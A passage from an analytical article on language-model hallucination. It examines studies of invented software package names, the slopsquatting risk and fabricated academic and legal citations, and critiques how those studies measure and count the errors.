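None of these theorems depends on what the false statements look like. Kalai and colleagues note that their main result still holds if one adds nonsense strings to the plausible ones and counts both nonsense and falsehoods as errors. A model could then reach the predicted error rate by writing gibberish. The nearly calibrated model that Kalai and Vempala construct is also unrealistic, because it picks its inventions at random from all unseen statements. It would hardly ever repeat one, whereas ChatGPT recommended arangodb in two separate conversations.

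The names that models invent usually have more structure than random strings. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude gave the name of an investment fund that doesn't fit the initials. All three were wrong, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek got the systematic part right by matching the initials, and differed only in the arbitrary part, the words themselves. The singleton bound doesn't distinguish these answers from each other or from a random string.

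The training objective favours realistic inventions over random strings. For simplicity, suppose that all package names have eight letters, which allows about 209 billion strings. Suppose also that a million of these follow the naming conventions, and that the real packages missing from the sample are a small part of that million. The model with a missing mass of 20 per cent would invent names at almost the same rate whether it spread that 20 per cent over all 209 billion strings or over only the million conventional ones. But spreading it over the conventional ones would give each missing real name about 209,000 times as much probability. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, so the penalty would be nearly 18 bits smaller each time one of those missing names appeared.

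So training a model to predict real names strongly favors guesses that follow naming conventions, which makes the false guesses look like the true ones. This favors composition, but it doesn't rule out faulty recall. If new packages often have names close to those of existing packages, training also favors giving probability to slightly altered copies of names the model has seen. Finding out how often each happens requires counts of the names that models actually invent.

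## Invented software package names

Names of made-up software packages are the easiest invented names to count, because anyone can look in a registry to see whether a package exists. A researcher can ask a model thousands of programming questions and check every package it names against PyPI (the registry for Python), npm (for JavaScript) or crates.io (for Rust). No comparable registry covers all people, and lists of publications have gaps.

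Whether a name counts as invented still depends on the date used for the check. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, treat a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, because the model can't have learned it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, treats it as invented if it didn't exist when the model wrote its name. Under either definition, a guessed name counts as correct if a package with that name existed by the relevant date. The counts therefore miss lucky guesses, and should miss more in a larger registry. Krishna and colleagues counted about 3.4 million packages on npm, 605,000 on PyPI and 170,000 on crates.io. They suggest that this difference in size may help explain why the eleven models they tested invented packages least often in JavaScript, in 14.7 per cent of answers on average, against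 23.1 per cent in Python and 24.7 per cent in Rust.

### Three large counts

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models from 2023 and early 2024. Half of their programming tasks came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. To collect package names, they read the install commands in each answer, gave the model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, and asked the model which packages would help with the original task. They then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. The models are now outdated, but nobody has published a larger collection of invented names with this much detail about their form.

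Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered each question once. In version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, he checked every candidate name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) studied Rust, whose packages are called crates. Its 2,794 tasks came from Stack Overflow, the documentation of functions in open-source projects, and package descriptions that a model had rewritten as tasks.

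| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Python, JavaScript | Python, JavaScript | Rust |
| Models | 16 | 5 | 6 in the main test |
| Answers | 576,000 | 199,840 | 16,764 |
| Invented share of package mentions | 19.7% | 3.6% to 5.0%, by model | 22.2% |
| Distinct invented names | 205,474 | 2,282 | 5,647, leaving out modules |

Rates in 2024 varied widely around the average of 19.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT models invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they named, while the open-source models invented 21.7 per cent. By 2026 this gap had closed among leading models, since the openly available DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 4.8 per cent, within the range of the commercial models. The lowest rate hardly changed, from 3.59 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo on Python in 2024 to 3.63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 on both languages together in 2026.

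Models invent more package names when the real packages are less familiar. Spracklen and colleagues asked 16 models about topics and packages popular in 2023 and about older favourites, and all 16 invented more Python packages on the recent questions. Churilov's test of newer models three years later found the same pattern, with inventions in 3.1 per cent of package mentions for the 2023 questions and 2.3 per cent for the older Stack Overflow questions. The newer models had presumably seen the 2023 packages in training, so they probably made more errors because less text mentions those packages, rather than because their training data ended too early. This agrees with the statistical theory's emphasis on rare facts.

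### Errors in the counts

Programs import modules, and a module's name can differ from that of the package that contains it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of the Python package opencv-python, which programmers install under that name but import as cv2. Anyone who collects package names from import lines will therefore count some real packages as invented.

Churilov made this mistake in earlier versions of his paper, and correcting it along with several others lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of 1,394 apparent inventions, including 189 import names of real packages, 51 names that belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 strings that no registry would accept as a name. The list he used to match modules to packages covers only about 1,157 import names, so the remaining count probably still includes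 some correct code.

The Rust count may contain larger errors of the same kind. Zheng and colleagues report that 45.47 per cent of the invented names they counted were modules, mostly from Rust's standard library, which the models had used as separate packages. The most frequent was std::thread. But their program treated any text before a double colon as a possible package name, and a line that begins "thread::" is correct Rust if an earlier line has imported std::thread. If the program didn't check for that earlier line, some of those names came from correct code.

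Five of the ten most frequent entries in their list look even more doubtful. They are the names of standard Rust types (RefCell, u32, TcpListener, HashSet and Poll) with a stray t in front, and together they occur 1,348 times. Programs often store a tab as a backslash followed by a t, so a script that skipped the backslash would produce these strings. This is an inference from the list, but it seems much more likely than several models adding the same letter to unrelated names. Zheng and colleagues warn that their program may have mistaken other identifiers for packages.

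Two of their other results fit this suspicion. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), invented 20.4 per cent of its Rust packages, and a version 64 times larger invented 20.1 per cent. Raising the larger version's temperature from 0 to 5 also left its rate at about 21 per cent. At a temperature of 5, a token that was ten times less likely than another becomes only 1.6 times less likely, so we'd expect much more nonsense unless another setting limited the choice of tokens. In Python, Spracklen and colleagues found that open-source models at their highest temperatures named more nonexistent packages than real ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute the flat Rust rates to a shortage of Rust in the training data. That could be right, but we'd also expect rates that barely changed with model size or temperature if the extraction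 program produced a steady share of the errors.

### How close invented names come to real ones

Both studies measured the edit distance from each invented name to the nearest real one.

| Edits to the nearest real name | Python, 2024 (distinct names) | Rust, 2026 (occurrences) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% | 40.8% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% | 45.7% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% | 13.5% |

Spracklen and colleagues conclude from the Python figures that most invented names aren't small slips. Zheng and colleagues found that 86.48 per cent of occurrences in Rust were within five edits of a real name, and conclude that Rust inventions are mostly minor variations on real names. The two columns count different things, though Zheng and colleagues describe the results as a sharp contrast between the languages.

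The Python column counts each of 76,489 distinct names once, although the models produced invented Python names 192,643 times. The Rust column counts a name every time it occurs. Suppose a model invents one name that is close to a real package and writes it 99 times, then invents 99 distant names and writes each once. Near misses make up 1 per cent of its distinct names but 50 per cent of the occurrences. The Rust figures cover 13,332 occurrences, more than the 10,779 inventions in the main test, so they must include answers from other runs, presumably the tests of model size and temperature. Repeating the same tasks in those runs would give recurring names even more weight.

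Among the names that all five of Churilov's models invented, those one edit from a registered package make up 52 per cent of the names and 58 per cent of the mentions. A difference of this size between the two counts wouldn't explain the whole gap between Python and Rust, but it was measured only on names that are already common.

Zheng and colleagues also examined how the invented names differ from the nearest real ones. In 32.96 per cent of occurrences, the real name had a hyphen and the invented one did not. They take this to mean that models run words together where Rust's convention is to separate them. But Rust doesn't allow hyphens in names within code, and Rust programmers write type names as several capitalised words with no separator. All four of the examples they print match types in well-known Rust libraries. At least some of the missing hyphens therefore probably come from the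 study's program mistaking a type for a package, and each such mistake adds a near miss to the count.

Among the invented names within three edits of a real package's name, 59.6 per cent shared a beginning with it and 69.5 per cent an ending. These figures also mean little, because two names that differ by only three characters will usually share one or the other. To share neither, they would need edits at both ends.

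### What edit distance can and can't show

Edit distance can make a name look original when every part of it is real. Adding "-client" to the name of a real package takes seven edits, which puts the result in the most distant group of the Python figures, even though "-client" is one of the most common package endings.

In Churilov's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked for shared code that a program's monitoring modules could build on. Its answer used the monitoring system OpenTelemetry and loaded @opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger, which doesn't exist on npm. (The part before the slash is a scope, a prefix that belongs to one publisher, so nobody else can register the name. Churilov chose his examples for this reason, so they aren't a random sample.) The same answer correctly used @opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http, whose name gives the type of data and then the format. OpenTelemetry's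 actual package for sending traces to the program Jaeger is @opentelemetry/exporter-jaeger. The invented name is six edits away from it, but the model only applied the naming pattern of neighbouring packages to one that doesn't follow it. This kind of composition would be hard to recognise from the edit count.

*VulLibGen* (2023) describes a system in which a language model names the packages that a security flaw affects. The system replaces a nonexistent name with the closest real one, using edit weights set by hand because models change names a token at a time rather than a character at a time. A model may add the seven characters of "-client" in one or two steps.

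The opposite error arises because almost any short string has a near neighbour in a large registry. There are about 309 million strings of six lower-case letters, and 9,526 of them lie within two substitutions of any given one. If a registry held 100,000 six-letter names scattered at random, a random six-letter string would have on average

100,000 × 9,526 / 309,000,000 ≈ 3.1

of them within two substitutions, and a 95 per cent chance of having at least one. At twelve letters, even a million scattered names would leave it a chance of about one in two million. A distance of 2 therefore means very little for a short name and a great deal for a long one. Real names also cluster around common words, which makes it easier still for a conventional invention to land near one.

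Of the 104 package names that all of Churilov's models invented, 81 were within two edits of a name on npm (about 4.2 million names) or PyPI (857,000). He decided that this was not very informative and used a limit of one edit instead, which 54 of the names met. That test is stricter, but it still doesn't show how many names would have met it by chance.

None of the three studies compares invented names with a baseline of random or recombined names. *ConfuGuard* (2025), which presents a system for detecting packages with deceptively similar names, pairs unrelated real names at random as a control. But this only shows how far apart two arbitrary names are, whereas the studies of invention compare each invented name with the nearest of several hundred thousand names, which will be much closer.

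A baseline would be easy to build. One could split real names into parts, join the beginning of one to the end of another, discard any that already exist, and measure how far each remaining name is from the nearest real one. Or one could take packages registered after a certain date and measure how close each name is to an older one. Until somebody does this, the Python figures show that most invented names aren't simple misspellings, but not how many the models composed. In the Rust figures, close matches should occur by chance less often because crates.io is the smallest of the three registries, but the extraction problems make those figures hard to rely on.

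### Real names in the wrong place

Some invented package names are real names of something else. This is a kind of faulty recall in which the model uses a real name in the wrong place. Researchers can test for it by searching for an exact match, without measuring the distance between names.

Modules are the clearest case. Four of the 16 npm names that all of Churilov's models invented belong to the web framework Ember and account for 148 of the 209 mentions. One has the form @ember/service. Ember has modules with names like this but ships them inside its main package, so nobody can install them separately. As in the huggingface-cli case, the models gave the right name for a module where a package name belonged.

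A name can also be right except for its publisher. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested @js-bits/coverage-istanbul-loader, which doesn't exist, for measuring how much of a program its tests cover. The real package is published as @jsdevtools/coverage-istanbul-loader. Faulty recall explains this error much better than composition does, because no general convention would lead a model to put the words "coverage", "istanbul" and "loader" together in that order.

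Confusion between programming languages is harder to establish. Spracklen and colleagues found that 6,705 of the 76,489 invented Python names, or 8.7 per cent, were real packages on npm, the JavaScript registry. Only 663 matched packages on eight other registries combined. The researchers conclude that JavaScript is the one significant source of confusion. But npm is by far the largest registry, so a model that composed plausible names without drawing on JavaScript would still often produce one that exists there.

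Rust can serve as a rough control, since there's less reason to expect models to confuse it with Python. npm matched 37 times as many of the invented names as Rust's crates.io did, but it was also 20 times larger by Krishna and colleagues' counts. npm therefore had about 2,000 matches per million packages, and crates.io had about 1,100. npm's rate is still nearly twice as high, so models may sometimes confuse Python with JavaScript, but registry size seems to explain most of the difference.

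The same caution applies to Zheng and colleagues' finding about Rust. They judged that 38.9 per cent of the invented names that occurred more than ten times, excluding modules, clearly belonged to another language or to a system such as Windows. They don't compare this with how often an ordinary Rust package shares its name with something in another language or system.

Very few of the invented names belong to packages that used to exist. Lanyado had suggested old training data as one possible cause of his results, and Spracklen and colleagues expected to find many such cases. They used download records to list 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 and had since disappeared. Only 133 of the invented names, or 0.17 per cent, were on this list. This is the strongest result against any one form of the faulty recall explanation, because it doesn't depend on a measure of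 distance or a judgement of similarity. It doesn't rule out the other forms, since a model can also misremember a package that still exists.

### Names built from the question

If a model composes a package name, we'd expect it to use words from the task. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, tested this on four models from the GPT and Llama families, using questions from Stack Overflow. They used BERT, an older language model, to represent the meaning of each invented name and each word of the question as a list of numbers, then scored how similar each name was to each word. Between 52 and 57 per cent of the invented names, depending on the model, scored above 0.6 with at least one word. In 5 to 11 per cent of cases the score was 1, which they take to mean that the model used a word from the question as the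 package name.

They conclude that models tend to focus on a single word when they fabricate a name. The result supports the idea that models compose names, but less strongly than it seems to, because real packages also have names that describe what they do. A fair test would compare the invented names with the correct ones in the same answers. Long questions are also more likely to produce high scores, because the score is the best match among all the words in the question. These objections apply less to the exact copies, which fit the earlier point that ChatGPT could have taken arangodb from Lanyado's question.

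In PHP, a language for building websites, a package's full name consists of a vendor name and a package name, separated by a slash. Li and Gao found that models often left out one of the two, and that this was the main reason for PHP's high rate of invented names. When they asked GPT-4o-mini for a single package, its rate of incomplete names was 61 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the original question. So models don't always follow even a strong naming convention. A request for just a package name may lead the model to use the simpler format that most other languages have.

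The wording of a request affects whether the model invents packages. Of the Python packages that GPT-4o-mini used to answer the original questions, 8.4 per cent did not exist. This rose to 37.1 per cent when Li and Gao explicitly asked for a package. Raj and Sahu report a similar range across their 300 prompts, from at most 10 per cent on routine coding to between 40 and 73 per cent on prompts they wrote to elicit invented packages.

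This is good evidence for failure to abstain, and it also affects how we should read the largest count. When Spracklen and colleagues asked which packages would help with a task, they told the model to reply with only a list of packages, beginning with a package name. A model that followed this instruction couldn't reply without naming a package. The unrequested install commands give a better idea of ordinary use. For Meta's CodeLlama 7B, 16.2 per cent of the Python packages in these commands were invented, compared with 26.1 per cent of all the packages it named. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, and it is reversed for the smallest DeepSeek model.

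A model can invent packages even when it can also name suitable real ones. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a request for Python packages that work with the tools of a European weather centre. Llama-3.1-8B answered with a mixture of real and nonexistent packages. According to the paper, the model has some of the relevant knowledge but does not reliably separate valid names from merely plausible ones. This agrees with the statistical theory, which explains invention as poor judgement.

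### Which names come back

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented package and put each one to the model ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43 per cent of cases, never in 39 per cent, and one to nine times in only 18 per cent.

A model is unlikely to repeat an invented name in ten out of ten answers unless the name has a very high probability. If the model produces the name in 60 per cent of its answers, the chance of ten in a row is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6 per cent. For that chance to reach one in two, the name must appear in about 93 per cent of answers. So for a large share of the questions, the invented name was by far the model's most likely answer, and random sampling can't be the main cause.

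A separate test supports this. Spracklen and colleagues had the software discard unlikely tokens before each draw. If inventions came from unlucky draws, this should have made them rarer, but the rate of invented names rose slightly, by 1.16 per cent on average. The arangodb example behaved the same way at a lower temperature.

However, the temperature settings may partly explain the two groups. In their main test, Spracklen and colleagues generated code at a temperature of 0.7 but asked for package names at 0.01, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer. If they kept these settings for the repeats, a name that came directly from the original question would return nearly every time, while a name that came from asking about the model's own code could disappear when the model wrote different code. The 43 per cent would then overstate how often programmers see the same invented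 name at ordinary settings.

The invented names that always recur fit both composition and faulty recall. The 39 per cent that never recur fit composition better, because faulty recall of a particular package should produce the same wrong name again.

### Agreement between models

Most invented package names come from only one model, but some are shared. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that 81 per cent of distinct invented names came from only one of them. They concluded that inventions are generally specific to a model. Li and Gao concluded the same after finding an average overlap of 0.62 per cent between the four models they tested. But Churilov found 104 names that all five of the models he tested had invented.

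These results are compatible. The 104 shared names are about 5 per cent of the 2,282 distinct names in Churilov's data, so most invented names are not shared by all the models. But the shared names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42 per cent. On average, each shared name appears about 26 times and each of the others fewer than twice. Counting distinct names gives equal weight to a name that one model wrote once and a name that five models wrote dozens of times.

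Rare names also have little opportunity to overlap. A name that occurs only once in the whole collection must come from a single model, even if every other model would have produced it on another attempt. Spracklen and colleagues recorded an average of 2.5 occurrences per invented Python name across 16 models, so many names were bound to appear in only one. Common names have more opportunity to overlap, and Churilov's shared list includes only names with at least five mentions, so the 42 per cent partly reflects this selection.

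Comparing models in pairs avoids some of this. For each pair, Churilov divided the number of invented names the models shared by the number of distinct names the two invented between them. This measure, called Jaccard similarity, averaged 0.22. If two models invented equally many names, that means each shared about 36 per cent of them with the other. This is far more overlap than Li and Gao found, perhaps because Li and Gao's older and smaller models invented many more names, and so produced more that appeared only once.

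Training on similar text probably explains some of the agreement. Li and Gao found overlaps of 6 per cent within the GPT family and 11 per cent within the Llama family, well above the average for all four models. But the most similar pair in Churilov's test, with a similarity of 0.34, was DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different developers. Anthropic's two models were one of the least similar pairs, at 0.18. Churilov suggests that shared training data or similar naming habits explain the high figure, but says he can't tell the two explanations apart from his data.

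In the Rust study, which allows a more direct comparison, Zheng and colleagues found an average similarity between models of 0.44 for modules that the models had apparently mistaken for packages, and 0.16 for other inventions. If models compose names, they should agree more where a convention leaves little choice, and a standard module has only one name. But some of this agreement would also arise if the modules were correct code that the program misread, because correct code tends to use the same modules.

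Churilov proposes two reasons why all models produce the same invented name. The first is that models extend a naming convention too far, as with Ember's modules, which is composition. The second is that tutorials and forum posts refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and every model developer trains on the same posts. In that case a model may be accurately recalling an error in its training text, which none of the three explanations quite covers. An invented name that is one edit away from a real package's name could easily come from such a post, and only a search of the training data would show whether it did.

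### Slopsquatting

Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can find out which names models invent and publish malicious code under them for programmers to install. People call this slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Names that several models invent repeatedly are the most useful to an attacker, because one registration can reach the users of all of them. Such attacks seem to be rare so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, or about 1 per cent, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others. Churilov's list of the names that several models invented had been public by accident for most of that time.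 People registered those names no more often than the rest, but the sample was too small to detect anything less than roughly a tenfold increase. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed because they contained malware.

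## Invented citations, case names and web addresses

A package name is one short string, so when it is wrong, there is little to examine except how much it differs from real names. A citation has several fields, including authors, title, journal or conference, year, volume, page numbers and often an identifier that links to the work online. Each field can be real or wrong on its own, and a citation can also combine real fields that don't belong together. This makes it easier to see how a model put the citation together.

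*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reproduces a reference from a 2025 conference paper. The reference lists "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", by Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black, as pages 1 to 15 of volume 10 of the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, published in 2022. No such article exists, but all three people are real researchers in that field, the journal is real, and its volume 10 did come out in 2022. Everything that follows from a convention is right, including the match between volume and year, but the title and page numbers are wrong because they can only be memorised.

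### Recurring patterns

Many of the best examples of invented citations come from published papers. Sakai and colleagues searched 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conference series and found nonexistent references in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 invented citations that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

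People also garbled references before chatbots existed. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. An average of 0.89 per cent of the papers from 2020 to 2024 contained an invalid citation, compared with 1.61 per cent of those from 2025. The increase fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the earlier rate was already more than half the 2025 rate. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may copy bad references from secondary sources. A model probably wrote most of the examples below, but we can't be sure of any single case.

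Invented author lists often combine real researchers from the right field who did not write the work together. Sometimes a few names in a real list are changed. A NeurIPS paper cited MuSR, a real test of reasoning in language models, but left out two of its authors and added Kyle Richardson. It also placed the work at EMNLP 2023, when it had appeared at ICLR 2024. Other lists have no visible connection to the field. Ansari reports an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", and Xu and colleagues report one on watermarking by "Alex Brown and James Wilson".

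Other invented citations pair a nonexistent title with a real venue. One of Ansari's examples is "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", supposedly from the 2023 meeting of ICASSP, a signal processing conference. The citation gives its pages as 1 to 5. Papers from that meeting usually do have those page numbers, so they can be predicted from convention, though one would normally have to look them up.

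A false citation can alter a real paper's title while keeping its subject and sometimes its most distinctive word. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of alteration: replacing a technical term, paraphrasing the title, and writing a new title on the same topic. Shi, Sun and colleagues used these edits, along with changes to authors and other fields, to produce 2,500 false citations for testing detection software, so their collection illustrates the possible errors but can't show how often models make each one.

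Sakai and colleagues found an invented citation titled "TEMPO: Temporal representation prompting for large language models in time-series forecasting". A real 2024 paper by different authors is titled "TEMPO: Prompt-based Generative Pre-trained Transformer for Time Series Forecasting". The shared acronym could be a coincidence, since TEMPO is an obvious choice for work on time. But both titles also combine prompting with forecasting, which makes faulty recall more likely.

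Ansari describes a similar citation, "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping", supposedly from the 2022 computer vision conference CVPR. A real paper from that conference is titled "Neural RGB-D Surface Reconstruction". Ansari nevertheless classified the citation as total fabrication, a category for citations that don't overlap with any real work. Ansari put 66 of the 100 citations in this category. But all three examples that Ansari describes from it name a real journal or conference, and Ansari did all the coding alone, so the figure is weak evidence of how many citations a model composed from nothing.

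### Identifiers, web addresses and court cases

Identifiers divide most clearly into a systematic part and an arbitrary part. Papers on arXiv, a public server for preprints, have an identifier whose first four digits give the year and month. The remaining digits number that month's papers in order of arrival. Anyone who knows the date can write the first part, but the second has to come from memory or a search. Ansari's examples of unfinished citations include an identifier with the correct systematic part for May 2023 and four Xs in place of the arbitrary part.

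One reference in Sakai and colleagues' collection gives the arXiv identifier 2402.12345, which leads to an unrelated paper. The first four digits stand for February 2024, and the rest number that month's papers in order. Ansari calls attaching a working identifier to the wrong work "identifier hijacking", but a model can do this without having any particular paper in memory. Once a month has 12,345 papers, practically every lower number also belongs to a real paper, so a guessed identifier will often lead to one.

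Another of these identifiers is harder to explain by chance. The model gave it to an invented 2021 paper on few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a handful of examples. It leads to a widely cited July 2021 survey of prompting methods, much the same subject. The server received at least 13,586 papers that month, so a random guess would hardly ever have found a famous one in the right specialty. The model probably recalled a real number and attached it to the wrong title.

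Journal articles usually have a DOI, an identifier made up of a prefix assigned to the publisher and an ending the publisher chooses. Some publishers build the ending from the year and the paper's number, and others use a code that nobody could guess. Web addresses vary in the same way. The link given for the invented article on language learning leads to a real article in the same volume of the same journal, about a language model called Canine. We would expect this if the model that invented the citation had learned the form of the journal's addresses and guessed the article number.

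Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of 931 real papers, asked for the full reference and checked each field separately. The models gave the right year in 88.3 per cent of cases and the right journal or conference in 87.6 per cent. They did worse on the more arbitrary fields, which were page numbers (77.5 per cent), DOIs (75.5 per cent) and issue numbers (72.0 per cent). The models lost accuracy on DOIs mostly by leaving the field out. Invented values were most common in page numbers, at 4.5 per cent.

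In 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, filed a brief that cited several cases ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty. American lawyers cite a decision by the volume, series and page of the printed reports, followed by the court and year. One of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the citation 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which means a 2019 decision by the appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, printed at page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. Volume 925 does contain decisions from 2019, but page 1339 is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision by a different court.

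ChatGPT also wrote text for the *Varghese* opinion, and that text cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 decision at 516 F.3d 1237. The Supreme Court decided the real case of that name in 1996, and its citation is 516 U.S. 217. ChatGPT got the parties and the number 516 right but the series, page, court and year wrong. The false year fits the false series, because volume 516 of F.3d contains decisions from 2008. ChatGPT seems to have invented *Varghese*, but for *Zicherman* it seems to have reproduced part of a real citation and filled in the rest according to convention.

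Lawyers have continued to file such citations. By late 2025, a public database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions about invented material.

### How often models invent citations

Walters and Wilder (2023) made one of the first careful counts of invented citations. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent. Many of the invented references combined real authors with fictitious titles.

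The wording of the request has a large effect. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four older models 144 questions from six areas of scholarship and collected 17,443 citations. Each model answered every question under five sets of instructions. The first, the baseline, asked for a paragraph with five citations. The second required publication dates within a window, typically five years long, that ended in 2025. The third asked for a broader survey with eight citations, the fourth told the model not to claim access to memorised documents, and the fifth combined all three constraints. The table gives the share of citations that the researchers' software matched to a real work.

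| Model | Baseline | Date window | Survey | No claims of memory | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

Some of the remaining citations were real. The software left between 36 and 61 per cent unresolved because they only partly matched a real record. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and judged 16 to be invented and 4 to be real, but could not decide on the other 15.

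The most informative result came from requiring citations to fall within a range of dates. At most 2.7 per cent were dated outside it, even as the share of real works dropped sharply. A model can write any year the user asks for, but it can't change when a real paper was published. If it composes a citation field by field, it will meet the date requirement and fill in the other fields, which is what the models did here.

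When Zhao and colleagues asked models for five citations, the average number returned never fell below 4.9, however few of them were real. This is strong evidence that the models failed to abstain. Random sampling doesn't explain the result, because the researchers set the temperature to zero.

Naser's audit covered ten models and 69,557 citations in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The share of citations that software could not confirm ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all models, the share was 74.1 per cent when prompts asked for recent advances and 55.0 per cent when they asked for the most important papers. Both are well above the overall rate of 41.7 per cent, probably because that figure includes prompts that supplied real papers for the model to choose from. The models' rates are therefore likely to be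 higher than their overall figures when a prompt supplies no papers.

These rates also depend heavily on what counts as a match. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 28.9 per cent under Naser's strict rule and 14.0 per cent under a looser one.

In the main prompt of the study, Naser told models to cite at least eight papers, and only ones they were confident existed. A model that could recall only five would have had to break one of these instructions. GPT-5-mini produced about half as many citations as most of the others and had the lowest rate of invention, so it may have listed fewer papers instead of inventing more.

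Naser also ran a control in which the prompt told the models not to cite anything. No model produced a citation in 3,030 answers, and Naser concluded that asking for citations causes models to invent them. The control shows that the models followed the instruction, but not whether they would invent citations if the prompt didn't mention them.

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 13 models and 40 fields of computer science. Of 331,809 usable citations, 50.3 per cent were invalid, and the rate ranged from 14.2 per cent for DeepSeek to 94.9 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan. The prompt demanded an exact number of "realistic and credible" references and forbade an empty answer, so these rates apply to models that had no way to decline. The prompt also named a representative paper from each field. In artificial intelligence, every citation from Grok 4 was invalid, and a manual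 check found that the model had made most of them by combining parts of the example papers. Because those papers were in the prompt, the composition can be seen directly.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the 13 models could recognise invalid citations. They showed each model 50 valid and 50 invalid ones, and the models classified an average of 38 per cent correctly. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The score is so far below chance that we suspect the test counted unusable answers as mistakes, so it is weak evidence about the models' judgement.

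### Publication year and fame

Xu and colleagues also sorted the citations by the publication year the model gave. The invented share rose steadily, from 27.61 per cent of citations dated 2000 to 98.75 per cent of those dated 2025. The obvious explanation is that recent papers appear less often in the training text, because other papers have had less time to cite them. Papers published after training ended do not appear at all. Twelve of the 13 models came out in 2025, so they can have learned little about papers from that year.

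But the model also makes up the year of an invented citation. In a fast-growing field most real citations are recent, so a model will tend to give an invented one a recent date. This alone would raise the share of inventions among citations with recent dates. A citation dated 2000 is also likely to be a classic, because people have mostly stopped citing the other papers from that year. The figures therefore reflect the fame of papers and the model's tendency to choose recent dates, as well as the age of papers.

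Rao and Callison-Burch avoided this problem by choosing the papers themselves. The models got 92.7 per cent of fields right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022 and 82.0 per cent for rarely cited papers from 2015 to 2025. For papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too new to be in the training data, they got 65.0 per cent right. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2 per cent for the highly cited papers to 41.4 per cent for the newest.

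These models had web search, so part of the gap may come from search engines covering obscure papers less well. But memory clearly matters too. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, 48 of them famous, and still got 85.1 per cent of the citation fields right.

Other comparisons show the same pattern. In Naser's audit, 26.6 per cent of citations were unconfirmed in AI, where much of the literature is free online, compared with 50.1 per cent in structural engineering, where much of it is behind paywalls. Naser also cites a mental health study by Linardon and colleagues, in which GPT-4o invented 6 per cent of its citations on major depression but 28 to 29 per cent of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. The real papers that models cited in Naser's data were unusually well known. Their median citation count ranged from about 360 to over 1,100, depending on the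 model, whereas a typical paper in these fields has between 50 and 100 citations.

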